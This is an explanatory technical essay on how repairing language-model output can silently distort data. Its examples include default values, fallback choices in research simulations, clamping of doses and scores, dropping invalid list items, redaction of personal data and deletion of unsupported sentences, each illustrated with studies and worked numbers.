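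A default that a developer chose deliberately can also mislead. In an example from the documentation of *llmjson*, a schema requires an age and sets its default to 25, so the input `{"name": "Alice"}` comes back with Alice's age as 25. Anyone who later analyses the ages will find too many 25-year-olds and have no way to remove the invented ages. If the developer sets no default, the package inserts a standard value for the type.

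APIMatic's *no-schema-default-for-required-property*, a rule for checking descriptions of programming interfaces, advises against giving required fields a default. It is off unless a developer enables it, and it produces at most a warning. dottxt's *optional fields*, guidance from a company that makes structured-output software, recommends requiring only the fields the application needs. If every field is required, the model has to invent whatever the source does not contain. In the insurance example, the status should remain required, and the claim should stop if it is missing. The claimant's phone number can be optional and left out.

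### What a gain on a benchmark can show

Conversion can help because models often get the content of a tool call right but its form wrong. *Beyond Prompts* (Zhao, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) describes PRISM, a system that automatically searches for improvements to a harness. One language model groups failed tasks by cause, and another proposes changes to the prompt or to the middleware, the code that inspects each tool call before it runs. PRISM tests the proposals on tasks with known answers and keeps the best.

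One test used the multi-round part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), where a model passes a task if its tool calls lead to the same final state as the answer key. GPT-5.4-mini passed 51.0% of the held-out tasks with the original harness. The score rose by 5.8 percentage points on average when PRISM could change only the prompt, and by 14.2 points when it could also change the middleware. The BFCL rules shown in the paper are all deterministic repairs. One renames the argument `expression` to the required `math_expression`, and others convert types or unwrap JSON.

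The 8.4-point difference does not measure rewriting alone. PRISM's middleware could also block a call and return an error so that the model tried again, or refuse a call until an earlier step had been completed. The two variants also came from separate searches, which could find different prompts. On a telecom support benchmark, PRISM added no middleware, yet the variant allowed to add it gained 10.1 points, compared with 6.8 for the prompt-only variant. Still, BFCL checks argument names and types exactly, so it would be surprising if correcting them contributed little.

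PRISM also did better when restricted to these three kinds of middleware. When Zhao and colleagues let it edit the harness's execution logic freely, its average gain on BFCL fell from 14.2 to 6.5 points. They warn that loosely constrained edits can change what a tool call means, and recommend that people review and test the generated code before release.

In a retail benchmark, PRISM found a rule that blocks a call instead of rewriting it. The model sometimes requested a change to an item under an order number that didn't match it. The middleware could detect the mismatch from earlier responses, but either the item number or the order number might have been wrong. It therefore returned an error that named the item's actual order and left the correction to the model.

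PRISM used the benchmark's answer key to discard rules that did more harm than good, and the remaining rules also worked on 600 held-out BFCL tasks of the same kind. But the 14.2-point gain is a net figure, so it could also come from rules that repaired 100 of the 600 tasks and broke 15 others. Researchers can find those 15 with the answer key, but a deployed system doesn't have one, so the broken calls would look like the rest.

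Such a benchmark result is good evidence for rules that depend only on the tool's schema, but weak evidence for rules that depend on what users mean. If a function has only one argument that could hold a formula, renaming `expression` to match it is correct for every user. But a rule that removes the comma from "1,500" could score perfectly on a benchmark written by English speakers and then fail for German customers, who use the comma as a decimal separator.

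Answer keys can also contradict the schema. *SPRING-5* (Huang, 2026) reports a BFCL function for adding a database server where the answer key requires a nickname argument that the published schema doesn't include. A rule that removed undeclared arguments would therefore fail these tasks even though it follows the schema, and a rule that added a nickname would pass.

Huang's own benchmark consists of tools with deliberately flawed documentation. In 54% of the wrong answers, there was no rejected call, refusal or retry, so a deployed system might have had no sign of the error. The share in ordinary use may be quite different, because Huang selected flaws that were likely to cause silent errors. Coercion can add to these silent errors by turning a call that the tool would have rejected into one that it accepts.

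### Fallback defaults in research code

Researchers who run experiments with many language models also have to decide what to do with unreadable replies. Filling in a default value keeps the simulation going but adds a data point that no model produced.

Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, had models play a repeated game with their neighbours in a network and compared them with people who had played it earlier. In each round, a player chose GREEN (cooperate) or BROWN (defect). If a model's call failed ten times, the code entered GREEN. The paper calls this a safe default, and it does keep the program running. But the study mainly measures the share of players who choose GREEN, and each default raises that share.

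Let *f* be the share of choices that come from the default and *q* the share of GREEN among the real ones. The measured cooperation rate is then

(1 − *f*)*q* + *f*.

In one of the networks, the main model cooperated 29.1% of the time and people 36.8%. If 5% of the model's choices had been filled in with the default, GREEN (cooperate), a true rate of 29.1% would have appeared as 32.6%, almost halving the gap between the model and people. Neighbours also see each other's choices, so a filled-in GREEN could influence what they do next.

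The main model, Llama 4, produced no such parsing failures, so the defaults did not distort the main results. They are a greater concern in the study's comparison of nine models, because failure rates can differ enormously between models. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that a rule for extracting answers failed on 98.7% of one small model's replies to a set of science questions and on none from a larger model in the same family. A model that failed that often in the game would have looked extremely cooperative. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues saw formatting errors mostly in the first round, so defaults could also create high cooperation at the start followed by a decline, which is the pattern that people showed.

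In *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels*, Hirota, Kanna and colleagues (2026) studied whether 50 models would agree on a time of day after seeing their neighbours' estimates. When a model repeatedly failed to answer, the code reused its previous estimate and marked it as a fallback. This favours no particular time, but it makes the model look as if it had considered its neighbours' estimates and kept its own. Reusing estimates can therefore slow agreement or preserve an old disagreement.

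The average fallback rate was at most 3.18% in any condition, but reached 37.87% in one trial. The researchers excluded the reused estimates from the failed model's summary, but those estimates were still shown to its neighbours and counted in the neighbours' measures of local agreement. Including all the reused estimates changed none of the study's main classifications. This is reassuring about how the researchers counted them, but it can't show how the panel would have developed if the model had answered.

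In El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, four models chose whether to hunt a stag together or a hare alone. After an unreadable reply, the code prompted the model once more. If the second reply was also unreadable, the code flagged the round and excluded it from the statistics. It never assigned a choice based on words in the reply, which was wise because a model that compares both options will mention both. Even in readable replies, the reasoning occasionally favoured one animal while the final choice named the other.

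Excluding rounds with failed replies avoids inventing choices, but it can still skew the result if failures are more common in some situations than others. For example, if models wrote garbled replies mainly after another player had betrayed them, excluding those rounds would remove many of the rounds when trust was lowest and make cooperation look too high.

If 5% of choices are missing and the cooperation rate among the rest is 29.1%, the rate over all choices must lie between 27.6%, if every missing choice was BROWN, and 32.6%, if every one was GREEN. Excluding the missing choices gives 29.1%, while filling them all in as GREEN always gives the top of the range. The range doesn't account for the missing choices' effect on other players. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages influence a model's judgements, excluded 7.09% of replies, most of them from two models, and similarly checked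 its results by filling the gaps with unfavourable values. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) justified its exclusions by showing that failures were below 3% for every model and about equally common in the conditions it compared.

Some defaults are meant to represent a missing answer. *From Debate to Decision* (2026), in which several models discuss multiple-choice questions, replaced each unreadable answer with equal probabilities for all the options. This affected 764 of 99,744 answers. The default favours no option, but it makes the group look less certain.

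Recording a value as "unknown" is also honest, but only if later steps treat it as unknown. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) labeled a judge model's unreadable verdicts "unknown" and then counted them as safety failures. That is a cautious choice when the goal is to decide whether to release a model. In a comparison of models, though, it would make a model look less safe than it was if its answers often led the judge to write unreadable verdicts.

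Reducing the number of failures makes the choice of default less important. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026) allowed 4,096 tokens per answer on mathematics problems because unreadable answers can distort how often models seem to change their answers. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), fewer than 0.01% of 486,620 grading calls needed a more tolerant parser, few enough that a researcher could read every failed reply.

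## Clamping numbers and dropping invalid items

Clamping replaces a number outside a permitted range with the nearest end of that range. For a range from *low* to *high*, the rule is

clamp(*x*) = min(max(*x*, *low*), *high*).

The inner part raises anything below *low* to *low*, and the outer part lowers anything above *high* to *high*. Numbers inside the range stay as they are. Every number above the range becomes *high*, so nobody can recover what the model wrote from the result.

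### Three doses that all become 10

Suppose a model copies prescriptions into a database, and the schema limits the dose of one drug to between 0.5 and 10 mg.

| What happened | The model wrote | Intended dose | After clamping |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decimal point in 5.0 went missing | 50 | 5 mg | 10 mg |
| The model gave the dose in micrograms | 5000 | 5 mg | 10 mg |
| A specialist deliberately prescribed a high dose | 12 | 12 mg | 10 mg |

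Clamping doubles the intended dose for two patients and cuts it by a sixth for the third. All three records now pass validation with the wrong dose. Clamping also makes the error harder to notice from the average. The raw doses average 1,687 mg, which is obviously too high. The clamped doses average 10 mg, which looks plausible, although the intended doses average 7.3 mg.

Clamping at the lower end can do similar damage. A dose of 0 may be an instruction to stop the drug, but the rule changes it to 0.5 mg. It does the same to −1, which some programs use to mean "unknown". In the fast-food example from Guardrails AI, a quantity outside the range of 1 to 10 triggers a fix that the documentation doesn't define. If that fix is clamping, an order for 12 portions of fries becomes an order for 10, and an item that the customer cancelled, with a quantity of 0, becomes an order for 1.

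An out-of-range number is also evidence of errors in other records. If a model wrote 5000 because it confused micrograms with milligrams, it may have made the same mistake with a dose of 5 micrograms. That record would show 5 mg, a thousand times too much, and would pass the range check. Clamping the 5000 to 10 removes the evidence that would give someone a reason to look for such records. If the schema had a separate field for the unit, the program could convert 5000 micrograms to 5 mg instead of clamping the number.

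### Action aliasing

Researchers in reinforcement learning have analysed the same loss of information mathematically. Reinforcement learning trains a program, called a policy, by rewarding actions that turn out well. To protect equipment, developers often add a filter that replaces each unsafe action with the closest safe one. If an action is a single number and the safe actions form a range, this filter is the clamping formula.

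*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) describes a side effect called action aliasing. When the filter maps several unsafe actions to the same safe action, they all lead to the same next state and earn the same reward. The critic, the part of the training system that estimates how good each action is, then can't distinguish a slightly unsafe action from a wildly unsafe one, so the policy gets no signal to move back towards the safe range.

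The paper illustrates this with a simulated four-rotor drone. Without the filter, the policy reached the best action, which was also safe, after 50 updates. With the filter, the policy settled on an unsafe action, and the closest safe action was not the best one. The proof assumes that the critic's estimates are perfect, and errors in them can make the problem milder.

A common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward during training, based on how much the filter changed the action. The penalty is often proportional to the squared distance between the original action and the safe one. On the dose scale, it would be 4 for 12 mg and about 25 million for 5000 mg. Markgraf and colleagues tested two training algorithms. With one of them, penalties improved performance clearly on two balancing tasks and slightly on an energy-management task, but slightly worsened it on a navigation task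 where the best route ran close to obstacles.

A team that compares clamped records to improve its prompts has the same problem. Suppose a new prompt fixes the unit error, but the model still drops a decimal point. Its answer falls from 5000 to 50, but both numbers are recorded as 10. To see the improvement, the team has to store the raw number alongside the clamped one.

### When the number is a command

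Clamping makes more sense when the number controls a machine, because the bound then limits the machine to safe actions. If a model sets a heater to 90 °C and a rule lowers the setting to 25 °C, the room warms to 25 °C. The rule has overridden the model's choice, but the stored setting accurately records what the heater was set to do. *LLM-Steered Power Allocation for Parallel QPSK-AWGN Channels* (2026) gives safety as the reason for clamping the power budget that a language model proposes for a set of communication channels. If the model fails, the system adapts less well but stays within safe power levels.

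In *Benchmarking LLM-Guided Control-Plane Policies for Backend Fault Isolation in HAProxy*, Chauhan and Pendyala (2026) let language models control a load balancer, which distributes web traffic among servers. Every ten seconds, the model received each server's error rate. It could stop new traffic to a server or change the server's weight, a number from 1 to 100 that sets its share of the traffic. At each step, the model could take at most three actions, stop new traffic to at most one server, and change any weight by at most 50 points. The software dropped surplus actions and clamped larger weight changes.

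The limits took effect in 1.63% of the decision steps across 224 runs. In 120 steps the software clamped a weight change, and in 62 it blocked the removal of more than one server. Chauhan and Pendyala could count these cases because the log recorded both the model's original plan and the executed one. Some small models exceeded the limits much more often than average, in up to 5.2% of steps, while two of the best models never did. Developers can also use such counts to see which models need attention.

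A limit does less damage in such a loop than in a prescription record, because the model can act again. If it tries to lower a server's weight from 100 to 10 and the rule stops at 50, it can request the rest ten seconds later, with the results of the first change as input. People don't recheck a clamped dose in a database unless something prompts them to.

Limits on single steps don't make the decisions good, however. In one configuration, a small model caused nearly eight times as many errors for users as leaving the load balancer alone, even with the limits in force. Every policy in the study ran with the limits, so the results don't measure how much they helped.

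Insulin pumps are a harder case, since a dose can be a command and a sign of an error at the same time. Sarkar (2026), in *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control*, describes a system in which a language model proposes doses and fixed rules check them:

- If a dose would bring the insulin active in the body above the patient's limit, the system reduces it to the highest amount allowed.
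- If blood glucose is already fairly low and falling fast, the system replaces any extra dose with zero.
- If the proposed dose contradicts the model's own description, such as a large dose beside the words "glucose is falling rapidly", the system discards the output, returns to a low preset rate and alerts a person.

Reducing the dose to the limit prevents the worst outcome, but the limit is the most the patient can safely have, and the patient may need much less. If a lost decimal point turns 1.5 units into 15, the pump may still deliver far more than 1.5 even after the reduction. When a number is so large that it is most likely an error, it is better to discard it and alert someone. Sarkar tested the system only on simulated patients.

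### A robot filter that replaces actions

Some safety filters replace the whole action. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) tested one on robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Before each movement, the filter tried it in an exact copy of the simulator. If the copy showed a violation, such as pushing another object aside or pressing too hard, the filter simulated 15 alternatives from the same policy and chose the one with the fewest violations. If all of them were unsafe, it also tried two fixed fallback motions that lifted the arm.

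The share of episodes without a violation rose by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points in all eight combinations of policy and benchmark. This is good evidence for intervening in a machine's actions, but not for clamping. Limiting each movement to a fixed range would not stop an arm from knocking over a cup, because whether a movement is safe depends on where the cup stands. Bolla's filter also simulated each replacement before using it, whereas a clamp inserts the bound without checking that it suits the situation.

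Bolla tested the fallback motions separately on only one policy, where they accounted for much of the filter's effect on safety. With these motions alone, and no choice among the policy's alternatives, the safety rate was within 0.8 points of the full filter's on one benchmark and within 3.5 on another. A preset action can therefore be a good repair if the software can first predict its result.

That condition is hard to meet outside a simulator. When Bolla added errors with a median of 3.18 mm to the object positions that the filter received, the safety gain shrank by 70% on one benchmark and 34% on another. The filter also needed 5 to 8 seconds on average whenever it predicted a violation, although the robot moves for only a quarter of a second between decisions. On one benchmark, the filter also reduced the share of tasks that a policy completed from 88% to 83%.

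### When the number is a report

Clamping a number that reports a fact can make the report false. If a patient's temperature is 41.5 °C and a rule lowers the recorded value to 40 °C, the record understates the fever. When a dose field instructs a pump, 10 mg may be the most the pump should give without confirmation. But if the same field records what a patient has already taken, lowering 12 mg to 10 mg makes the record false.

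The scores that language models give when they judge other models' answers are reports too. AWS Labs' *Coverage for mcp/mission_judge/score.py* shows code that moves a judge's out-of-range score to the nearest end of a scale from 0 to 1. If a judge mistakenly used a scale from 0 to 100, a good answer scored 85 and a poor one scored 40 would both end up with a perfect 1. The code does read and clamp the score in separate steps, so that the calling program can store the original. It also treats text with no usable number as an error.

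*Inside the Unfair Judge* treated scores outside its 1-to-10 scale, such as 0 or 11, as invalid, logged them and left them out of the analysis. For a report, this is better than clamping, because an 11 might be an emphatic 10, a misprinted 1 or a number from another part of the reply. In a medical or financial record, a person should see the original value before the program uses the field.

### Finding clamped values in stored data

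Clamping often leaves a visible trace, because it gives a single value to numbers that would otherwise be spread out. Suppose a table of 1,000 doses has about five entries at each half-milligram step from 8 to 9.5 mg but 60 entries at exactly 10 mg. If there is no other reason for 10 mg to be so common, about 55 of those entries were probably clamped. A reader can't tell from the table which entries were clamped or what the original numbers were.

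A pile-up can have causes other than clamping. Doctors may often prescribe 10 mg because the drug comes in tablets of that size. Judge models also often give the highest score on a scale. In *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026), GPT-5-mini scored 2,284 answers on a scale from 1.0 to 2.0, and 82.1% of its raw scores were exactly 2.0. On a scale from 0.74 to 8.74, 25.6% were at the top.

Reviewers can also miss clamping that did happen. If a rule clamps three doses in 1,000, the extra entries at 10 mg will look like chance variation, though each may have harmed a patient. Logging every clamp with its original value avoids both problems.

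### Dropping invalid items from a list

Deleting the items that fail validation can also make a list pass. The *json_repair* documentation gives an example of two records, one with a score of 85.6 and the other with "N/A", where the schema requires a number. Salvage mode keeps only the first record. The table compares this with two other treatments, the first of which requires a schema that permits null.

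| Treatment of "N/A" | Records | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the record with null as its score | 2 | 85.6, from one score |
| Drop the record | 1 | 85.6 |
| Replace it with 0 | 2 | 42.8 |

Dropping the record doesn't change the average of the known scores, but it changes anything that depends on the number of records. If these are exam results, the second student is missing from the class list. A program that looks for students without a score, so they can sit the exam later, will find none.

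The average changes as well when the dropped items differ from the rest. Let *N* be the number of items, *k* the number dropped, *m* the average of those kept and *d* the true average of those dropped. The reported average then differs from the true one by

(*k* / *N*)(*m* − *d*).

For example, an expenses program receives 100 correct claims and drops 5 because they exceed a limit in the schema. The remaining 95 average €80 and the dropped ones average €900. The program reports an average of €80 instead of €121, and a total of €7,600 instead of €12,100, which is 37% too low.

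Failures can also cluster on particular questions. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), unreadable judge output removed 30 of 210 responses, including every response to two questions. The remaining 180 responses contain no data on how the models did on those two questions, which the paper warns may not be missing at random.

The effect of a missing item depends on the list. A cook will notice when an item is missing from a shopping list, but when a food is missing from a list of foods to avoid, the cook will assume it is allowed.

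### Dropping an item and checking the rest

Dropping an item is safer when another check can detect what the deletion removed. The documentation of *Formwork*, a Python library that checks and repairs structured model output, gives the example of a meal plan for which the model must choose foods from a catalogue and come within 5% of a calorie target. Its first answer includes quinoa, which isn't in the catalogue, and misses the target. A fixed rule deletes the quinoa. The program then returns the list of foods to the model with the calorie error, and the second answer passes.

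If the target is 2,000 kcal and the remaining foods supply 1,700, the plan has to go back to the model. If they supply 1,920, the plan is within 5% of the target and passes without a replacement for the quinoa. The example also gives the model a minimum amount of protein but has no rule to check it, so a deletion could take the plan below that minimum unnoticed. The program doesn't regenerate the model's note to the user either, because the note broke no rule, so if the note recommended the quinoa, it would still do so after the quinoa was removed.

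Formwork's developers ran a small pilot with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite on three kinds of task at three levels of difficulty. They ran each of the nine combinations once with the library's deterministic repairs off and once with them on. Seven of the nine runs succeeded with repairs off, and all nine succeeded with them on. The average number of tokens fell from 600 to 589.

The documentation describes these results as a pilot, and two extra successes are weak evidence. If repairs made no difference and the two failures were distributed randomly among the 18 runs, both would occur in the group without repairs about a quarter of the time. One of the two extra successes was on the hard meal-planning task, where every version without deterministic repairs failed and the full library passed in its only run.

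The pilot also judged success only by whether results were valid, not by whether a dietitian would prefer the repaired plans. But Formwork logs which repairs ran and records that a repaired output was invalid on the first try, so a developer can find the altered plans and compare them with the model's originals.

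## Redacting words and deleting sentences

Redaction removes words from a text or replaces them with a placeholder. The program may redact the wrong words. Even when it redacts the right ones, it can change the meaning of the words that remain, whereas dropping an item from a list leaves the other items unchanged.

### How a program redacts a text

A redaction program first looks for spans, the stretches of text to remove. Search patterns find email addresses and phone numbers well. Names follow no pattern, so many programs also use a named-entity recogniser, a trained model that labels words as people, places, dates and so on. *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared four designs on 100 synthetic résumés. The design without a recogniser searched for patterns and the applicant's own name, and it missed all 100 names of people listed as references.

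Two detectors may mark overlapping spans. In "Greta Fontaine Clinic", one might mark the first two words as a person and the other might mark the whole phrase as an organisation. Yashwant and colleagues keep the span that starts first, or the longer one if both start at the same word. Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Redactor*, keep the span with the highest confidence score.

The program then deletes each span or replaces it with a placeholder. *Handling fix results for streaming* (Chen, 2024) shows how Guardrails AI's library turns "John lives in San Francisco" into "`<PERSON>` lives in `<LOCATION>`". Some programs also restore the original words later. *LLM-Redactor* replaces names in a prompt with placeholders, sends the prompt to a cloud model, and puts the names back wherever the answer contains exactly the same placeholder.

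Restoration fails if anything has altered the placeholder in the meantime. In one of Chen's examples, a second repair converts the text to lower case, which turns the placeholder into `<person>`. When the library streams an answer, it runs the two repairs separately and merges the results, so the placeholder keeps its capitals. The same two repairs can therefore produce different texts depending on whether the answer is streamed. Chen also warns that the merge can mangle text where repairs overlap.

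This kind of redaction is only partly deterministic, because a fixed rule replaces the span but finding it often takes a learned model. Developers can still make the model's decisions repeatable by fixing its version and settings. Rorris, Stanitsa and colleagues (2026), in *Morpheus*, did this for a program that redacts Greek hospital notes, and each of the 6,747 clinical terms they checked was treated the same way in both runs. But developers can't tell from the model's code what mistakes it will make, as they could with a short list of banned words.

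### What different placeholders preserve

Redaction can destroy information about who did what and when, even if detection is perfect. This invented text describes a loan: "On 3 March, Ana lent Ben €500. On 10 March, Ben repaid Ana."

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Deletion | On , lent €500. On , repaid . |
| One placeholder per type | On `[DATE]`, `[PERSON]` lent `[PERSON]` €500. On `[DATE]`, `[PERSON]` repaid `[PERSON]`. |
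| Numbered placeholders | On `[DATE_1]`, `[PERSON_1]` lent `[PERSON_2]` €500. On `[DATE_2]`, `[PERSON_2]` repaid `[PERSON_1]`. |
| Invented names and shifted dates | On 14 April, Eva lent Leo €500. On 21 April, Leo repaid Eva. |

With one placeholder per type, a reader can't tell whether Ben or somebody else repaid the loan. Numbering the placeholders makes this clear but still hides the seven days between the two dates. Morpheus keeps such intervals by moving all dates in a document by the same random number of days, so a researcher can still calculate how long a patient stayed in hospital.

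Numbering names works only as well as the program can tell which names belong to the same person. Yashwant and colleagues' program gives each distinct name its own number, ignoring capitalisation. "ANDRE KOWALCZYK" and "Andre Kowalczyk" both become `[PERSON_1]`, but "Andre" on its own becomes `[PERSON_2]`, so a model could conclude that part of the résumé describes somebody else. The program would also give two people called Ana the same number.

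Morpheus inserts invented names instead of placeholders. This helps protect privacy because if the program misses a real name, a reader can't easily tell it from the invented ones. But a reader also can't easily tell that a name was replaced, so the repair is silent. A visible placeholder shows that something is missing and roughly what it was, so a reader who needs the original can ask for it. If people will act on the text, visible placeholders are usually better.

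### Drug names mistaken for people

Medical text is hard to redact because many of its terms, such as drug brands and eponyms like "Parkinson's disease", look like names. Rorris and colleagues measured the resulting errors on 500 synthetic discharge notes. Their program removed 96.59% of 7,937 identifiers, but it also altered 190 (2.82%) of the 6,747 clinical terms it should have left unchanged.

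Drug names and eponyms made up 143 of those 190 errors. The program altered 35 of the 177 eponyms, about one in five, so the low overall rate is a poor guide to the risk for a note that depends on one. Because the program inserts invented names, a note could mention a syndrome that doesn't exist. The program never replaced one drug with another, because it took replacements only from lists of names and places.

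Rorris and colleagues compare their figure with results from an earlier study by Meystre and colleagues. In that study, 0.81% of the annotated clinical information coincided exactly with text that a program had removed, and another 1.78% overlapped partly. The redacted notes also yielded 1.2% to 3% fewer clinical concepts.

The Greek study counts a term as preserved if it still appears word for word. This detects a missing drug name, but it misses cases where every medical term is still there and the reader can no longer tell which relative had the disease. It also doesn't measure how much each loss matters.

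In *Not What the Doctor Ordered*, Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues (2025) examined whether the words that redaction systems wrongly remove are clinically relevant. They ran several systems on 204 referral letters to rheumatologists and 2,000 hospital discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, a public database. They first filled the summaries' existing placeholders with invented personal details. For three systems on each set, they then sampled 500 wrongly removed words. A computer scientist and a physician judged whether each loss was clinically relevant, and physicians rated its severity. High severity meant that the loss could affect diagnosis or treatment.

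In the table, the last column is an estimate that multiplies the share of relevant losses by the system's total number of wrong removals.

| Records | System | Clinically relevant, of 500 | High severity | Relevant losses per record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | Deidentify, modified | 22 | 15 | 4 |
| Letters | ClinicalBERT with Presidio | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| Letters | Llama 3.3 | 89 | 67 | 2 |
| Summaries | Deidentify | 444 | 387 | 14 |
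| Summaries | ClinicalBERT | 263 | 218 | 4 |
| Summaries | Llama 3.3 | 252 | 195 | 13 |

Llama 3.3 lost about half as many relevant words per letter as the other two systems because it removed far fewer words by mistake. A larger share of its wrong removals were relevant, at 18% of its sample against 3% and 4% for the others. Those low shares depend partly on how the researchers defined a mistake. The task covered only patients' details, so removing a doctor's name or a clinic's address counted as wrong, and such removals made up about 65% of the other two systems' samples.

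Most of the relevant losses were severe in every row. The study's guidelines give the example of removing "stop" from "stop smoking". An existing automatic measure, which compares the disease codes a model predicts before and after redaction, barely tracked the human judgements. A note can lose a test result or part of the patient's history and still get the same disease code.

### Why a removal rate needs a second number

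Rorris and colleagues point out that deleting a whole document removes 100% of the personal data in it. A removal rate is therefore no evidence of quality unless the developer also reports how much of the other content remains.

Yashwant and colleagues report that their three designs with a recogniser caught all 900 personal details in the résumés and kept all 600 job-related terms. These scores depend partly on a list of exceptions that the team wrote after the recogniser labelled "jack" in "pallet jack", a warehouse tool, as a person. The list cancels any detected name that contains a listed word. If it ignores capitals, it would also leave the name of a reference called Jack Miller unredacted.

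In *RedacBench*, Jeon, Kim and Shin (2026) score redactions by meaning instead of words. They listed 8,053 statements that a reader could infer from 514 emails and student essays. A set of 187 security policies determined which statements were sensitive. After redaction, a model checked which statements a reader could still infer.

| Method and model | Sensitive statements removed | Other statements kept |
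|---|---|---|
| Masking words, GPT-4.1 | 36.4% | 82.0% |
| Rewriting once, GPT-4.1 | 68.2% | 55.1% |
| Rewriting twice, GPT-5-mini | 80.9% | 37.6% |

The method in the last row has the highest removal rate in the study, but it also removed more than three fifths of the harmless content. Newer models may do better at rewriting. Masking may still fail to hide a fact even with a better model, because a reader can often infer it from the words around the gap. If someone writes about attending an internal meeting at a company, removing their job title doesn't hide where they work.

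Agyemang and colleagues found the same problem with descriptions such as a finance chief whose wife works for a competitor. A judge model classified 19 of 20 redacted texts of this kind as still identifying the person or organisation, so redaction can damage a text without making it private.

### Whether redaction makes answers worse

Two studies of general text seem to disagree about how much harm redaction does. Agyemang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen 3.5 4B, answer prompts before and after redaction, and asked a judge model which answer was better. The judge chose the answer to the unredacted prompt for 78% of 50 prompts with personal data and 80% of 50 prompts with secrets such as passwords. A judge from another model family chose it for 75% of 20 prompts.

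In *Redakto*, Saha, Röhr and Bießmann (2026) trained classifiers on original texts, tested them on redacted ones, and found little loss of performance in most tests. The classifiers had to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation, or identify the purpose of a doctor's remark to a patient. On the court task, three classifiers scored between 0.84 and 0.86 on the original judgments and between 0.82 and 0.86 on the redacted ones, where 1 is perfect. Placeholders that named the type of information lowered the scores least.

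These tasks rarely depend on the redacted words. In one of Saha and colleagues' examples, the program replaces "54-year-old" with `[DATE]`. The sentence still introduces a patient, so a classifier can label its purpose correctly, but a doctor choosing a treatment needs the age.

The judge in *LLM-Redactor* compared free-form answers, where any loss of detail can decide the comparison. If redaction made every answer slightly less specific, the judge could prefer the original every time, even if users hardly noticed the difference. The 78% shows how often the judge saw a loss, not how large the loss was. It also comes from small models and few prompts, and Agyemang and colleagues call this part of their evaluation preliminary. The two findings are compatible, and a developer should trust whichever test is closer to what users will do with the text.

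### Redacting what a model writes

All of these studies cover redaction of existing records or model inputs, whereas output repair redacts text that a model has written. Guardrails AI's privacy validator does this, and IBM's *Filtering foundation model content with AI guardrails* describes a filter for both inputs and outputs. The filter splits text into sentences, scores each for hate speech, abuse or profanity, and removes what it classifies as harmful.

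A recogniser that mistakes a drug name for a person's name in a hospital note can make the same mistake in a model's summary of that note, so the same kinds of error should appear in model outputs. Error rates measured on one set of texts won't reliably predict the rates on another, because they depend on how many name-like terms the texts contain.

Some redaction errors may do more damage in an output than in a prompt. The redacted word can be the entire answer. If a user asks who has to sign a contract, `<PERSON>` is useless. A filter for abusive language could delete the quoted threats from a summary of a harassment complaint, leaving the reader unable to tell what the complaint was about. When *LLM-Redactor* wrongly removes a drug name from a prompt, the restoration step can put the name back into the answer, although the model had to reason without it. A redacted output often goes straight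 to the reader, with no restoration step.

Leaving personal data in place also does harm. A support chatbot that quotes another customer's phone number has disclosed it, and the number may then remain in logs and debugging records. Yashwant and colleagues note that privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation require companies to protect these copies and eventually delete them. So developers can't always pass the text on unchanged to preserve its meaning. If redaction would make the answer misleading, the program can withhold all of it or let an authorized person see the original.

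### Deleting sentences that lack support

Some repair steps delete whole sentences that a source document doesn't support. Guardrails AI lists this as a fix for suspected hallucinations, statements a model has made up. Its validator finds the source passages most similar to each part of the output and uses a language model to check whether those passages support it. As with names, a learned model determines what to remove, and a simple rule removes it.

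*Reducing Hallucinations with Provenance Guardrails* (Mohiuddin, 2023) gives an example where deleting sentences works. A model has written that cats love lollipops, that owners can retrain cats to use a litter box, and that owners should reward cats with candy. The validator keeps only the statement about retraining, which is short but correct.

Other deletions can make an answer more dangerous. Suppose a health assistant writes these two sentences:

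"You can take ibuprofen for the pain. Do not take it if you are on warfarin."

Warfarin is a blood thinner, and taking ibuprofen with it raises the risk of serious bleeding. If the retrieved passages describe ibuprofen as a painkiller but don't mention warfarin, the validator may delete the answer's warning about warfarin. The patient then reads only "You can take ibuprofen for the pain." The passages support this sentence, but the advice is unsafe for anyone on warfarin.

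Deleting an exception makes a claim stronger, even though a shorter text usually claims less. The same happens when a rule cuts text to a maximum length and an exception is lost. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) uses a five-point scale on which 5 is fundamentally misleading. Omitting an important exception scores at least 3 if it makes a claim broader than the evidence warrants.

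The deleted sentence may also be true. "Unsupported" means only that the validator found no support in the passages it checked, which in Mohiuddin's example are the three most relevant ones. Guardrails AI's documentation describes one flagged sentence as not "false".

Later sentences can also depend on earlier ones. In *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025) show a maths solution that calculates a slope in two ways and then sets the results equal. An earlier filtering method deleted the second calculation but kept the step that used it. Their method keeps a step only if it also keeps the earlier steps it needs. At a 90% target for correctness, it kept at least 80% of the original claims.

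This method would not protect the warning about warfarin. Under its definition, if a whole argument is sound, so is any opening part of it. That suits a proof, because the steps before the cut are still true. But in the ibuprofen example, the opening part is the unconditional advice. A filter for instructions would also have to remove a recommendation whenever it removes an exception to it.

Both filters use conformal prediction, a statistical method, to set how strictly they delete. The program splits an answer into claims, scores each one and deletes those below a threshold. Developers choose the threshold using answers they have already checked, so that, for example, every remaining claim is true in at least 95% of new answers. The guarantee assumes that new questions resemble those used to set the threshold, and Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based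 LLMs Robust?* that it fails when they don't.

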